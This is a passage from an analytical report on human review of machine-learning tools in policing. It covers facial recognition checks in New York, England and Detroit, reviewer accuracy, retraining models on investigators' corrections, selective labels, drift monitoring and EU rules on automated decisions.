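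Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the model's real mistakes, and the absurd sentences in Axon's Draft One do not. A supervisor should also record how many correct outputs the reviewer rejects, because reviewers who know about the test may start rejecting anything that looks unusual.

A small test gives only a rough result. If an officer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but the officer's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Combining results across a team therefore makes more sense than ranking individual officers after one month. Planting errors is clearly useful for measuring attention. It is less clear whether it also makes officers more attentive to real errors, which a force could test by introducing planted errors in some teams before others.

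### A second independent reader

A second investigator can recover cases that the first wrongly rejected. In the earlier example, investigators reject about 4,790 flagged reports, including 90 from real victims. Suppose a second investigator, just as accurate as the first, reads all the rejected reports, and the force follows up any report that either accepts.

| | One reader | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
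| Victims found | 810 | 891 |
| False flags accepted | 248 | 483 |
| Precision after review | 77% | 65% |
| Recall after review | 81% | 89% |

At three minutes a report, the second reader takes about 240 hours and finds 81 more victims, or about three hours for each victim. The count of 81 depends on the table's assumption that the two investigators make unrelated mistakes. If half of the 90 reports are so vague that almost anyone would reject them, the second reader can recover at most about 45.

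The second reader also shouldn't know that the first reader rejected the report, since this could influence their decision just as a model's output could. Mixing in some accepted reports would hide the first reader's decision.

Requiring a second opinion only when someone disagrees with the model can discourage overrides. In Allegheny County, staff needed approval to reject a mandatory marking but not to follow it. They still rejected about a third of the markings, but they might have rejected more of the wrong ones without the extra step. A force could avoid this imbalance by having second readers check some of the accepted outputs too.

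### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers who never learn the outcomes of their cases have little chance to improve. Yale Scientific describes an experiment in which more than 600 untrained people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and learned the right answer after each prediction. They were right 64% of the time, close to the 65% achieved by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. The 64% figure alone doesn't show how much the feedback helped. In an earlier study with the same profiles, participants were right 62% of the time.

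Police officers rarely get such quick or complete feedback. An officer who rejects a flag may never hear from the victim again, and Lee's rearrest predictions would take three years to check. A second reading of past reports can give investigators useful feedback within weeks, but reviewers of violence predictions may have to wait for results on a large group of cases.

Feedback from one shocking case may make reviewers' decisions worse. The weaker bail judges detained more low-risk people after hearing about a violent offence by someone with no apparent connection to the defendant. Police supervisors who circulate only the cases that went badly wrong could encourage the same reaction. A summary of all the cases a reviewer has handled, including the correct model outputs they rejected, would show their performance more fairly.

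Experience doesn't seem to be a substitute for this. The good and bad judges had spent a similar number of years on the bench, and the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges were deciding a different question with different information, so this doesn't show that police officers make poor reviewers. But a force that gives the hardest reviews to its longest-serving officers without checking how often their overrides are right may be choosing the wrong people.

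## Are the required checks carried out in police facial recognition?

Police policies require people to check facial recognition matches before anyone acts on them, and outside inspectors have examined whether these checks take place. As a result, among police uses of machine learning, facial recognition has the fullest public record on whether human review happens. Most of this record concerns retrospective facial recognition, in which police use a recorded image to search for a suspect after a crime.

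### From a search image to an arrest

*Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, describes how investigators send a search image, for example from a security camera, phone or doorbell, to a trained colleague, who compares it with custody photos in the Police National Database. Software converts each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the search image is to each stored photo, and lists the most similar faces, known as candidates.

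The database is so large that a search can produce convincing candidates even if the culprit isn't in it. It holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology. If only one stranger in a million looked enough like the culprit to make the list, a search would still return about 16 strangers.

People then have to decide whether any candidate is the right person. A full set of checks looks like this:

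| Step | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| The operator prepares the search image | Whether the picture is good enough to search |
| The operator compares the candidates with the image | Whether any of them could be the same person |
| A second reviewer repeats the comparison | Whether the operator was right |
| A supervisor considers the result | Whether to send it to the investigator |
| The investigator looks for corroboration | Whether other evidence links the candidate to the crime |

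Police forces differ in the checks they require. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) describes a process in which a trained operator confirms a possible match, then an investigating officer reviews it again and follows up all reasonable enquiries. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before investigators receive a possible match. The policy uses the term "facial identification" for the human review, as distinct from the software's search.

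The operator, the second reviewer and the supervisor all consider whether two faces look alike. But the software has already chosen the candidates because they resemble the person in the image, so an innocent candidate will often look a lot like that person. Corroboration is a different kind of check because it relies on evidence other than the face, such as a fingerprint, a phone's location or stolen goods in someone's garage.

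### How accurately do people compare faces?

Most people can recognise a friend in a poor photograph but are much worse at deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this with a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a face and a list of candidates the software had selected from a large database of passport photos. They made errors on more than half of the adult faces.

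Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so training and selection seem to help more than routine practice.

A second reviewer can make face identification more accurate. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the separate judgements of several forensic examiners gave substantially more accurate results than relying on one examiner. In a police force, however, the second reviewer may already know what the first one decided, so their judgements may not be separate.

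In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged whether the faces matched. The earlier judgement influenced the volunteers' ratings about equally whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers trusted people more.

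Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, and the operator wrongly selects a candidate in 100 of them. If a second reviewer accepts one in ten of those candidates, 10 innocent people are still misidentified. If the reviewer knows the operator's choice and accepts half, 50 are.

Police officers' decisions in the street show a similar weakness. For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six trials, in which cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and counted 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and decided to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

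These figures show that officers rejected many false matches but still accepted enough of them to stop more people who were wrongly matched than correctly matched. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, so the figures don't show how often live facial recognition is wrong today.

Mike Neville, a former detective, founded a unit at London's Metropolitan Police for "super-recognisers", people who are unusually good with faces. According to figures he obtained, reported in the New Statesman, the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects in the year to March 2025 and identified 10,431 of them, including 2,126 with facial recognition software. Neville takes this as a reason to spend more on staff, but the figures don't show how many identifications were correct. Some probably came from officers who already knew the suspect, and recognising a familiar face is much easier than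 comparing strangers.

### Unrecorded reviews in New York

In November 2026 the inspector general for the NYPD reported on whether the department followed its own rules. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, about 33% of the Intelligence Division's recorded searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having received no supervisory review.

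This doesn't necessarily mean that investigators received a third of the division's matches without approval. The inspector general found the written requirement ambiguous, and a supervisor may have nothing to approve when a search finds no plausible candidate. Such searches can be very common. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches, so about 98% produced no lead. For New York, the share of forwarded candidates that no supervisor had approved would be more useful.

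The 33% also doesn't describe the department's main facial recognition unit. That unit, the Facial Identification Section, carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025.

The inspector general also found that authorised units had failed to document peer reviews. Without a record, neither an inspector nor a defence lawyer can tell whether a colleague compared the faces carefully or never reviewed them.

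Approval may also have been a formality when police asked for searches of other agencies' photos. Between October 2023 and October 2025, the NYPD logged 98 approved requests and referred them all to Customs and Border Protection, a federal agency. The approvals did not follow the policy then in force, and the records contained no refusals and little explanation of the reasons. All 98 requests may have been good, but the records can't show that supervisors considered each one.

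The investigation followed a complaint about searches through outside agencies, Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025). Biometric Update reports that an NYPD investigator had a fire department official use Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service, to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator. A judge later found that this clearly violated NYPD policy. An informal search like this can bypass the NYPD's peer reviewers and supervisors.

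Editing a photo before the search can also undermine the review. The NYPD's software includes a paintbrush and lets staff export photos to edit them elsewhere, which goes beyond what the policy allows. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators had edited images extensively, but said current staff don't. If an operator paints in part of a face and the second reviewer sees only the edited picture, the reviewer may find a match based on features the operator invented.

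New York's Local Law 55 of 2025 requires police to keep both the original and the altered image, record the changes and carry out annual audits. The NYPD rejected similar recommendations in 2022. It has since moved the Intelligence Division's requests into a central case management system, which should at least make missing reviews easier to find.

### Corroboration in England and Wales

The UK's policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, also visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and reported that November. According to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* adds that investigators did not always corroborate matches before taking action.

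LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. This doesn't show that such cases are rare. British police make more than 300,000 search requests a year, and forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations. The inspectors also couldn't determine whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

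Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, says some officers treated the software's probability scores as entirely accurate. It also warns that people could become suspects without any record of the reason, because forces don't always log their searches. Unlogged searches are hard to review because reviewers don't know they took place.

The Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users alongside the inspection. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

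Only 13% of eligible users responded to the survey, and they may have been more or less knowledgeable than those who didn't. An officer who gets the legal question wrong may still look for more evidence to build a stronger case. The survey therefore shows a gap in training, but not how often officers skip corroboration. Investigators who receive matches without using the database themselves may know even less, because most available training is for database operators.

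Forces are supposed to find such problems by auditing 1% of their facial recognition records. LBC gives the police chiefs' own figures on how many did so:

| Result | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

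The categories add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces met or exceeded the requirement, so the figure of two alone understates how many complied. The other 31 could not show that they had met it, although some with incomplete returns may have done the work.

A 1% audit is also too small to reveal much in a force that makes few searches. Several forces made fewer than 1,000 requests in the year to March 2026, so the audit would cover at most ten of their records. If investigators failed to corroborate a match in 5% of cases, an audit of ten would miss the problem about 60% of the time. A force with 25,000 requests would examine 250 records and could expect to find 12 or 13 such cases. Small forces could instead audit every search that led to an arrest, as long as the auditor looks at the investigation file as well as the search record.

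The National Physical Laboratory, which tests measurement systems for the government, found in 2024 that the algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the database's match threshold, which reduced both false and correct matches, then lowered it in November 2024 after forces gave feedback on how the higher threshold affected their operations. Lowering it made these checks more important, because reviewers had more false matches to reject.

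The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* lists staff training and plans to replace the algorithm among the Home Office's and police chiefs' responses to the bias. Training can protect people from false matches only if it reaches the staff who review them, and the survey suggests that much of it has not.

### What the data protection audits examined

The ICO has published the results of five audits since August 2025. One covered South Wales and Gwent together, and the others covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. The regulator made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. It found weaknesses in senior oversight, training, record-keeping and checks on accuracy.

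ICO (2025) audited the South Wales and Gwent police forces and found a high level of assurance, meaning that the forces had good procedures for protecting personal information. The auditors concentrated on governance and did not assess the technology in detail. This kind of audit can show that a force trains its operators and gives them written rules, but not how often they pick the wrong face.

Greater Manchester received a "limited" rating for retrospective searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*, it had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined staff roles for the technology. If nobody is assigned to review a match, each person involved can reasonably assume that someone else has done it.

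The Metropolitan Police received a "reasonable" rating in a sixth audit, published in November 2026. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports three urgent recommendations, all about retrospective searches. The ICO found that the force's data protection officer seemed detached from oversight of these searches. It also could not confirm that investigators followed the rules on how long to keep search images.

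In the first five audits, forces generally complied better with data protection rules when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. Part of the reason may be that cameras on a busy street attract campaigners and journalists, while an operator searching custody photos at a desk does not, even though both can lead to an arrest.

Essex Police paused its entire live facial recognition system before the audit after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The force's impact assessment had recorded only one false match in 383,000 scans, but that figure can't show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed, or whether the system found some groups more reliably than others.

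### Which checks failed before the wrongful arrests?

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had searched for the thief using a still from the shop's security video. An old driving licence photo of Williams was only the ninth-ranked candidate, but an examiner selected it as a lead. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft.

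The examiner's comparison was wrong, and the line-up did not correct it. Much as the examiner had, the contractor compared a face in a poor-quality video with a photo of someone who resembled it. She gave the detective a second opinion about the resemblance, but no new evidence that Williams had been in the shop.

In 2023, police investigating a robbery and carjacking used facial recognition to search for a woman seen on video at a petrol station. The software returned an old custody photo of Porcha Woodruff, and the victim then identified her from a line-up. Officers arrested her when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

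A victim's identification is normally stronger evidence than a contractor's opinion of a video. But facial recognition weakens a line-up because it selects someone who looks like the culprit. A witness with an imperfect memory may then pick that person because the other photos look less like the culprit.

Officers also had a reason to doubt the match that took no skill in comparing faces. They arrested Woodruff less than three weeks after the carjacking, so the woman on the video should have been visibly pregnant if she was Woodruff. Nobody had described the suspect as pregnant.

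Detroit already had a rule in 2023 that a match could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Detectives could satisfy this rule on paper by presenting the victim's choice from the line-up as additional evidence, but the rule did not ensure that this evidence was independent of the match.

In England, Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes. Police arrested him at home in Southampton, about 100 miles away, and held him for nine hours. Choudhury said he had never visited Milton Keynes. Accounts by the New Statesman and Big Brother Watch mention no evidence linking him to the burglary apart from the match, which suggests that police either failed to corroborate the match or did not try.

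Neville says that Thames Valley had about 40 trained super-recognisers and consulted none of them before the arrest. One of them might well have rejected the match. However, Neville trains these officers and has an interest in promoting their work, and the national procedure that the Home Office describes requires only a trained operator. Asking where Choudhury had been on the day of the burglary would have tested the match independently of the footage.

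New York police missed a similarly obvious warning in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams after using facial recognition in a public lewdness case. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

These cases can't show how often each check fails, because the public usually learns about a false match only after it has passed every check and led to an arrest. When an operator rejects a lookalike, or an investigator discovers that a candidate was abroad, nobody outside the force hears about it. But the cases show that several people can approve a match without anyone testing it against independent evidence.

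### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. According to the ACLU, which represented him, police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one. They must have independent, reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person in a photo line-up. The settlement closes the gap in the earlier rule, which let police treat a witness's choice from a photo line-up as sufficient support for the software's match.

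The city also agreed to train officers in the risks of facial recognition, including its higher error rate for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years, even if the department's leadership changes.

Detroit police have since used facial recognition much less. According to Biometric Update, they ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. All nine concerned Black men, and one produced an investigative lead.

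Detroit police clearly used facial recognition less, but the decline in searches is very little evidence about the quality of review. Detroit had one known wrongful arrest from 100 searches in 2023. If the risk were still 1% per search, there would be about a 91% chance of no wrongful arrest in nine searches. The absence of a new case would therefore be likely even if reviewers had not improved.

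The single lead is just as hard to interpret, because reviewers may have rejected weak candidates that they would once have forwarded, the suspects may not have been in the database, or the images may have been poor. With only one success in nine searches, the long-term share of searches that produce a lead could plausibly be from under 1% to almost 50%.

Searching less still protects people, because each search risks picking out an innocent lookalike. Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees Detroit's police, welcomed the low number and said the technology should be a last resort. Searching less may also leave some offenders unidentified. The low official count would be less reassuring if Detroit officers asked other agencies to search for them informally, as happened in New York, but there is no evidence that they do.

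Detroit could find out whether review has improved by examining what happened to each candidate. With nine searches a year, an auditor could read every file, repeat the face comparisons without seeing the original decisions, and check what independent evidence police had before each line-up or arrest. The audit of older cases could provide a comparison. If operators used to forward most lookalikes and now reject them, or detectives used to rely on line-ups and now find other evidence first, the files would show it even if there were too few arrests to reveal the change.

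## What happens when reviewers' corrections are used to retrain the model?

A model doesn't change when an investigator rejects one of its flags. The imagined sextortion model would give the same report the same score if it came in again. A correction affects future flags only after developers add it to the training examples, retrain the model and replace the old version.

### From a correction to a new version

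The investigator records a verdict on the flag and the reason for that verdict. A second person checks at least some of the verdicts, and developers add the verdicts to the training set. They retrain the model, then run the old and new versions on reports kept out of training. If the new version does better, the force puts it into use and keeps the old one in case it has to switch back.

*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes the early steps in a research project on police misconduct files in California. A model searches millions of pages for the notices that tell officers they are under investigation. Reviewers saw one page at a time with a label from a large language model, and pressed a key to mark it right, wrong or unclear. They marked about 88% of the labels right, 7% wrong and 5% unclear. The review program stored these verdicts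 in a separate column, so the team could still count the language model's mistakes. When the team built the training set, it gave a person's verdict priority over a language model's.

Developers also have to decide when to treat a verdict as final. In the earlier example, investigators accept 810 of the sextortion model's correct flags and 248 of its false ones. If developers used these verdicts immediately, 23% of the new "sextortion" labels would be wrong. Most of those mistakes will be discovered when someone calls the supposed victim, so it makes sense to wait for the call. The investigators also reject 90 genuine cases. Nobody calls those victims, so the labels stay wrong unless a second person rereads the reports.

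### What labels and comments can change

If investigators choose their verdicts from a fixed list, developers can use those verdicts directly to retrain the model. The verdicts are more useful if investigators also choose a reason from a list. For instance, staff who correct the undermining classifier, which is regularly retrained, may reject a report because a colleague already has the case. If they record that reason, developers could leave the report out of the training set instead of teaching the model that its content was irrelevant.

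A free-text comment can reveal a problem that relabelling can't solve. For example, an investigator might write that "the threat is in the attached screenshot". The sextortion model receives only the text of the report, so no number of corrected labels will help it detect that threat. Someone has to read the comment and decide whether to give the model different information, change the category or rewrite the labelling guide.

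Andrews's team made this kind of change after noticing that an early model confused notices to accused officers with notices to witnesses. The two kinds of notice have similar layouts and share much of their vocabulary, and the model counted only words and word pairs. The team added five measurements, including whether "you" appears near "subject" or near "witness". In the final model, the phrase "you are the subject" carried about five times the average weight. More yes-or-no labels would probably have helped less, because the early model had no good way to represent the difference.

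### What investigators expect from feedback

For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a UK agency about a tool the researchers were building. The type of crime is confidential, and the researchers could only take notes. Participants wanted people to check the tool's output, and one wanted to be able to make decisions manually. Another asked for regular updates to the categories and wider agreement on what they should be.

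One participant was happy to explain why they had changed an output, and another was happy to spend time on feedback that would improve the tool. These offers are encouraging, but the investigators made them before using the tool in daily work. One investigator also described the volume of cases as "enormous", so it's uncertain how long investigators would keep writing explanations.

Nowack and colleagues expect investigators to identify and correct biased output, and expect retraining on those corrections to make biased predictions less likely. They did not report testing this, which would have required comparing the model's errors for different groups before and after retraining, using labels from people who had not supplied the corrections.

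The researchers say they found no examples of potential bias while labelling the data. That is weak reassurance, because bias often shows only when someone compares many cases. Investigators can correct an unfair output only if they recognise it as unfair, and if most of them share a bias, retraining the model on their corrections will strengthen it.

In an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), also cited by Nowack and colleagues, participants who gave a system feedback trusted it less, and thought it less accurate, than those who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed. This may disappoint a force that hopes feedback will win staff over. The lower trust could still be good for oversight, since sceptical reviewers caught more errors in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

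### Learning from supervisors in Charlotte and Nashville

In the late 2010s, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, and Nashville, Tennessee, adopted a model that a University of Chicago research centre had designed to learn from supervisors. The model ranked officers by their risk of an adverse incident. *Deploying Machine Learning Models for Public Policy* (2018) gives unjustified force and sustained complaints as examples. The departments could then offer high-risk officers training or counselling.

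Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, in *Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville*, explain how supervisors' feedback was supposed to work. If a supervisor declined to intervene with an officer the model had flagged, and no incident followed, the system would give less weight to the model and more to that supervisor's feedback. Supervisors could also flag officers the model had missed, and their feedback would count for more if an incident followed. They could dispute the model's risk factors and write a note about what the model lacked, which the builders could use to improve it by hand.

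This design had two strengths. Supervisors were judged by later events instead of being assumed right, and they could report the model's misses as well as its false flags.

However, the later events were an unreliable test. If only one flagged officer in ten would have had an incident without intervention, a supervisor who declined every time would look right nine times in ten. As with West Yorkshire's domestic abuse tool, an intervention that worked would also make a correct flag look wrong. Supervisors may also have influenced what was recorded, since those in an officer's own chain of command investigate some complaints, according to Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *Internal Affairs 2023 Annual Report*.

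In Nashville, feedback from the police department changed what the model predicted. The developers first trained it to predict any adverse finding, including minor uniform violations. The department realised that the model flagged too many officers who went on to commit minor violations and too few who committed serious ones, so the developers retrained it to predict only incidents severe enough to lead to punishments such as dismissal or a suspension of several days. Supervisors' corrections to individual flags would not necessarily have led to this change.

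Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021) reports that, on historical data, the model correctly identified high-risk officers at a rate 75% higher than Charlotte's old rules did and produced 22% fewer false positives. That comparison doesn't show whether supervisors' feedback improved the model, and no evaluation of the feedback seems to be public.

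The university licensed the technology to the company Benchmark Analytics. In 2021, Chicago Booth Review listed Nashville among the cities using or testing the company's product. Charlotte bought a new platform from a vendor it did not name and put it into full use in May 2023. The old model drew on more than 1,100 risk factors, while alerts on the new platform depend almost entirely on records of force, pursuits, complaints and sustained violations. According to the Community and Police Collaboration Group's *Final Recommendations to CMPD* (2024), the department said the system's data points are confidential.

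The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's new platform produced 35 alerts in 2023, and supervisors added two. Commanders recommended no action in 32 of the 37 cases. The department doesn't mention in its description whether the platform learns from the commanders' responses, but they would be poor training data. Five positive examples a year are very few, and a decision not to act doesn't prove that an alert was wrong.

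### Labels only for what the model flags

Most police models lack even the limited check that Charlotte and Nashville had, because reviewers see only what the model flags. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. The sextortion investigators can't correct the model's 100 misses among the 94,150 unflagged reports. If developers label all the unflagged reports as irrelevant to get more training data, they will teach the model that those 100 genuine cases were irrelevant.

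The model can learn the reviewers' habits. Suppose that in the 90 genuine cases investigators reject, the threat comes from a former partner, and the investigators tend to see it as a relationship dispute. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in training, but these labels would all push the model toward dismissing threats from former partners. Selective adherence could then reinforce the habit.

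Suppose the retrained version stops flagging those 90 cases and also produces half as many false flags. If the same 100,000 reports came in again, the results would be:

| | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 810 |
| False flags | 4,950 | 2,475 |
| Precision | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Genuine cases the model misses | 100 | 190 |
| Genuine cases investigators reject | 90 | 0 |
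| Victims found | 810 | 810 |

The force finds the same number of victims and, at three minutes a flag, saves about 128 hours of reading. The investigators would notice fewer false flags and might conclude that the model had learned from their corrections.

But the 90 victims are now much harder to find. Under the first version, their reports were among the rejected flags, where one in 53 was genuine and a second reader could recover most of them. The retrained version leaves them among 96,715 unflagged reports, of which one in 509 is genuine. Investigators no longer see these reports, so they can't correct the mistake even if they later change their minds about former partners.

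The police response to a prediction can create another kind of feedback loop. *RUDI*, a guide to developing police models (Sayer, Polajnar and Spence, 2025), discusses an evaluation of the Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to identify people to help in order to prevent gun violence. People on the list became more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that the list led to more surveillance and enforcement. If developers retrained a model on those arrests, the extra police attention would make its predictions look more accurate.

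### Looking for missed cases

A force can find some of the missing labels by having staff read a random sample of unflagged reports. Under the first version, a sample of 1,000 would contain about one missed case on average, and none about 35% of the time:

(1 − 100/94,150)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35

Reading the sample would take about 83 hours at five minutes a report. After retraining, a sample of the same size would contain about two missed cases on average, and about 14% of such samples would contain none. The force therefore can't tell from one audit whether retraining has doubled the number of misses. It would have to combine audits over many months or find a more efficient way to search.

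Reports that score just below the threshold are a good place to start looking for missed cases. Suppose 60 of the first version's 100 misses are among the 4,150 unflagged reports with the highest scores. Staff who read 1,000 of those reports would find 14 or 15 missed cases. These reports are also useful for training because they are hard for the model to classify.

The other 40 misses are among 90,000 reports with lower scores, about one in 2,250. A force that audits only near the threshold will never find them. After retraining, some of the former-partner cases could also end up in this lower-scoring group, because the investigators' verdicts trained the model to give them low scores. Staff therefore need to read some reports from both groups and calculate an error rate for each.

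Andrews suggests a different division of work, in which software automatically rejects pages that score below about 0.1 and people concentrate on uncertain ones. People reviewed 462 pages for the final test, and none of the low-scoring ones was a notice. But about 2.6 million of the project's 2.8 million pages score below 0.1, and the published results imply that only 353 of the reviewed pages were not notices. Even if all 353 had scored below 0.1 and came from a random sample, the error rate could be as high as 0.85% by the rule of three, or about 22,000 missed notices.

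The real number is probably much lower, because the team chose many pages that resembled notices, and ordinary pages are easier to rule out. But if people never read low-scoring pages, they can't check this, and later versions of the model won't learn from any notices in those pages.

Police may also learn about missed cases from investigations. If detectives find other victims' pictures on a suspect's phone, staff can check whether those victims had filed reports and whether the model flagged those reports. These cases wouldn't be a random sample, since they would favour offenders with many victims, but they could reveal a whole type of case that the model misses.

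### Comparing the old and new versions

Developers need a fixed test set to compare versions fairly. If the reports in it change each month, a new version may do better only because that month's cases were easier. The set should contain reports that earlier versions missed, and its labels should come from people who haven't seen the model's output.

In Andrews's project, a separately labelled test set exposed a false improvement. Combining the team's model with a second type of model improved results in tests that relied largely on a language model's labels, but not on pages that people had reviewed. Andrews concludes that the combination had learned the language model's labelling quirks. On borderline pages, the language model had used the label "notice" about three times as often as the human reviewers.

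Those reviewers had seen another language model's label before deciding, which may have biased their verdicts towards it. A police force would have a bigger problem if the investigators who supplied the corrections also labelled the test set. In the sextortion example, the investigators accepted 810 genuine cases, and the retrained model flags all of them. It would have perfect recall if measured against their verdicts on the reports they had reviewed.

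The test set also needs enough relevant cases. With 30 sextortion reports, the first version would find about 27 and the retrained one about 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 300 reports, the expected results would be 270 and 243, a much more convincing difference. The force could build this set from confirmed cases, missed cases found by audits, and victims detectives identified in other ways.

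A fixed test set slowly becomes outdated as crime changes, so developers should also test each version on a recent sample. They shouldn't move reports from the fixed set into training, even if examples are scarce, because the model could then score well by reproducing labels it was trained on.

Sayer and colleagues recommend using data cards and model cards to record what the data contains and how developers built and tested the model. For each version, a force could also record the source of every label, the threshold, the test results and the person who approved the change. If the force later discovers that one team habitually rejected former-partner cases, developers can find that team's labels, have someone review them and retrain the model. The force should also record which version produced each flag, so it can search again for people a faulty version missed.

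### Deciding when to retrain

Drift can lower recall without giving reviewers any obvious sign of a problem. Suppose offenders begin using fabricated pictures, which adds 300 sextortion reports to the next 100,000, and the first version flags only 30 of them. If it performs as before on all other reports, recall falls from 90% to about 72%, while precision rises slightly, from 15.4% to 15.9%. Investigators would see the 30 flagged reports and could label them correctly, but they would give no feedback on the other 270.

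The College of Policing's monitoring guidance doesn't specify which measures forces should use to trigger human review, retesting and retraining, or what limits to set. A limit on precision alone would not have caught the drop in recall in either of these examples. A force would also need to audit unflagged reports and, for example, start a review whenever the estimated number of missed cases rises by half.

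The College of Policing also wants forces to retrain and retest tools at regular intervals, even if nothing has breached a limit, and to test riskier tools more often and more thoroughly. The investigators Nowack and colleagues interviewed had similar expectations. One suggested an annual review, and another thought someone might check the tool every month or year. A third wanted it to adapt when new kinds of information emerged, but "not week by week".

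Someone should find out why performance has changed before developers retrain the model. Sayer and colleagues list changes in crime, investigative practice and input software among the possible causes. If a new records system cuts off the end of long reports, the force should fix the system. Retraining might improve the model's score a little, but the model still wouldn't receive the missing text.

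When a supplier controls the model, the force may receive an upgrade it didn't request. The College of Policing tells forces to watch for changes that affect performance and to plan for stopping a tool, including the effects on other systems. A force with its own fixed test set can check an upgrade even if the supplier won't disclose how it retrained the model. But the force may not be able to find out whether the supplier used corrections from the force's investigators, or mixed them with corrections from other forces that define the category differently.

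Retraining also requires money and staff for as long as the force uses the model. Durham Constabulary, in northern England, used a model called HART to predict reoffending when selecting people for a programme outside the courts. Experts from the University of Cambridge helped to build it, but according to Sayer and colleagues, the force stopped using it because it lacked the resources to keep refining and refreshing it. Stopping was safer than continuing to use an ageing model, because custody officers would not have known how much less accurate its predictions had become.

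## What human review does the law require?

The College of Policing's guidance on testing and monitoring creates no new legal obligations, so a police force can fall short of it without necessarily breaking the law. The binding rules require less than the guidance does. Some apply to individual decisions and require a person to be involved before a model's output seriously affects someone. Others apply to the model and require the force or its supplier to check the data, test the system and monitor its performance.

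### Decisions made by software alone

The EU's main rule on automated police decisions is Article 11 of *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive. Member states must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises them. That law must protect people's rights and at least let them ask for someone at the police force to intervene. Police follow the national laws that put the directive into effect, so the details vary by country.

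The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, software made it alone, and it matters enough to the person affected. A roadside camera that spotted a phone in a driver's hand and automatically issued a fine would meet all three conditions. If an officer examined each picture and decided whether to issue the fine, the prohibition would not apply.

The directive is stricter about sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, health and sex life. Even an authorised automated decision can't be based on this information without suitable safeguards. States must also prohibit profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone) that results in discrimination on these grounds. That prohibition has no exception for cases where an officer makes the final decision.

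Article 11 doesn't specify how much the officer has to do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers most organisations outside law enforcement, has a similar rule on automated decisions. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection and ethics, quotes European regulators' advice that an organisation with no legal basis for fully automated decisions can still use profiling if it significantly increases human intervention. This is sensible if the person really decides, but it also gives organisations a reason to add someone mainly to take the tool outside the rule.

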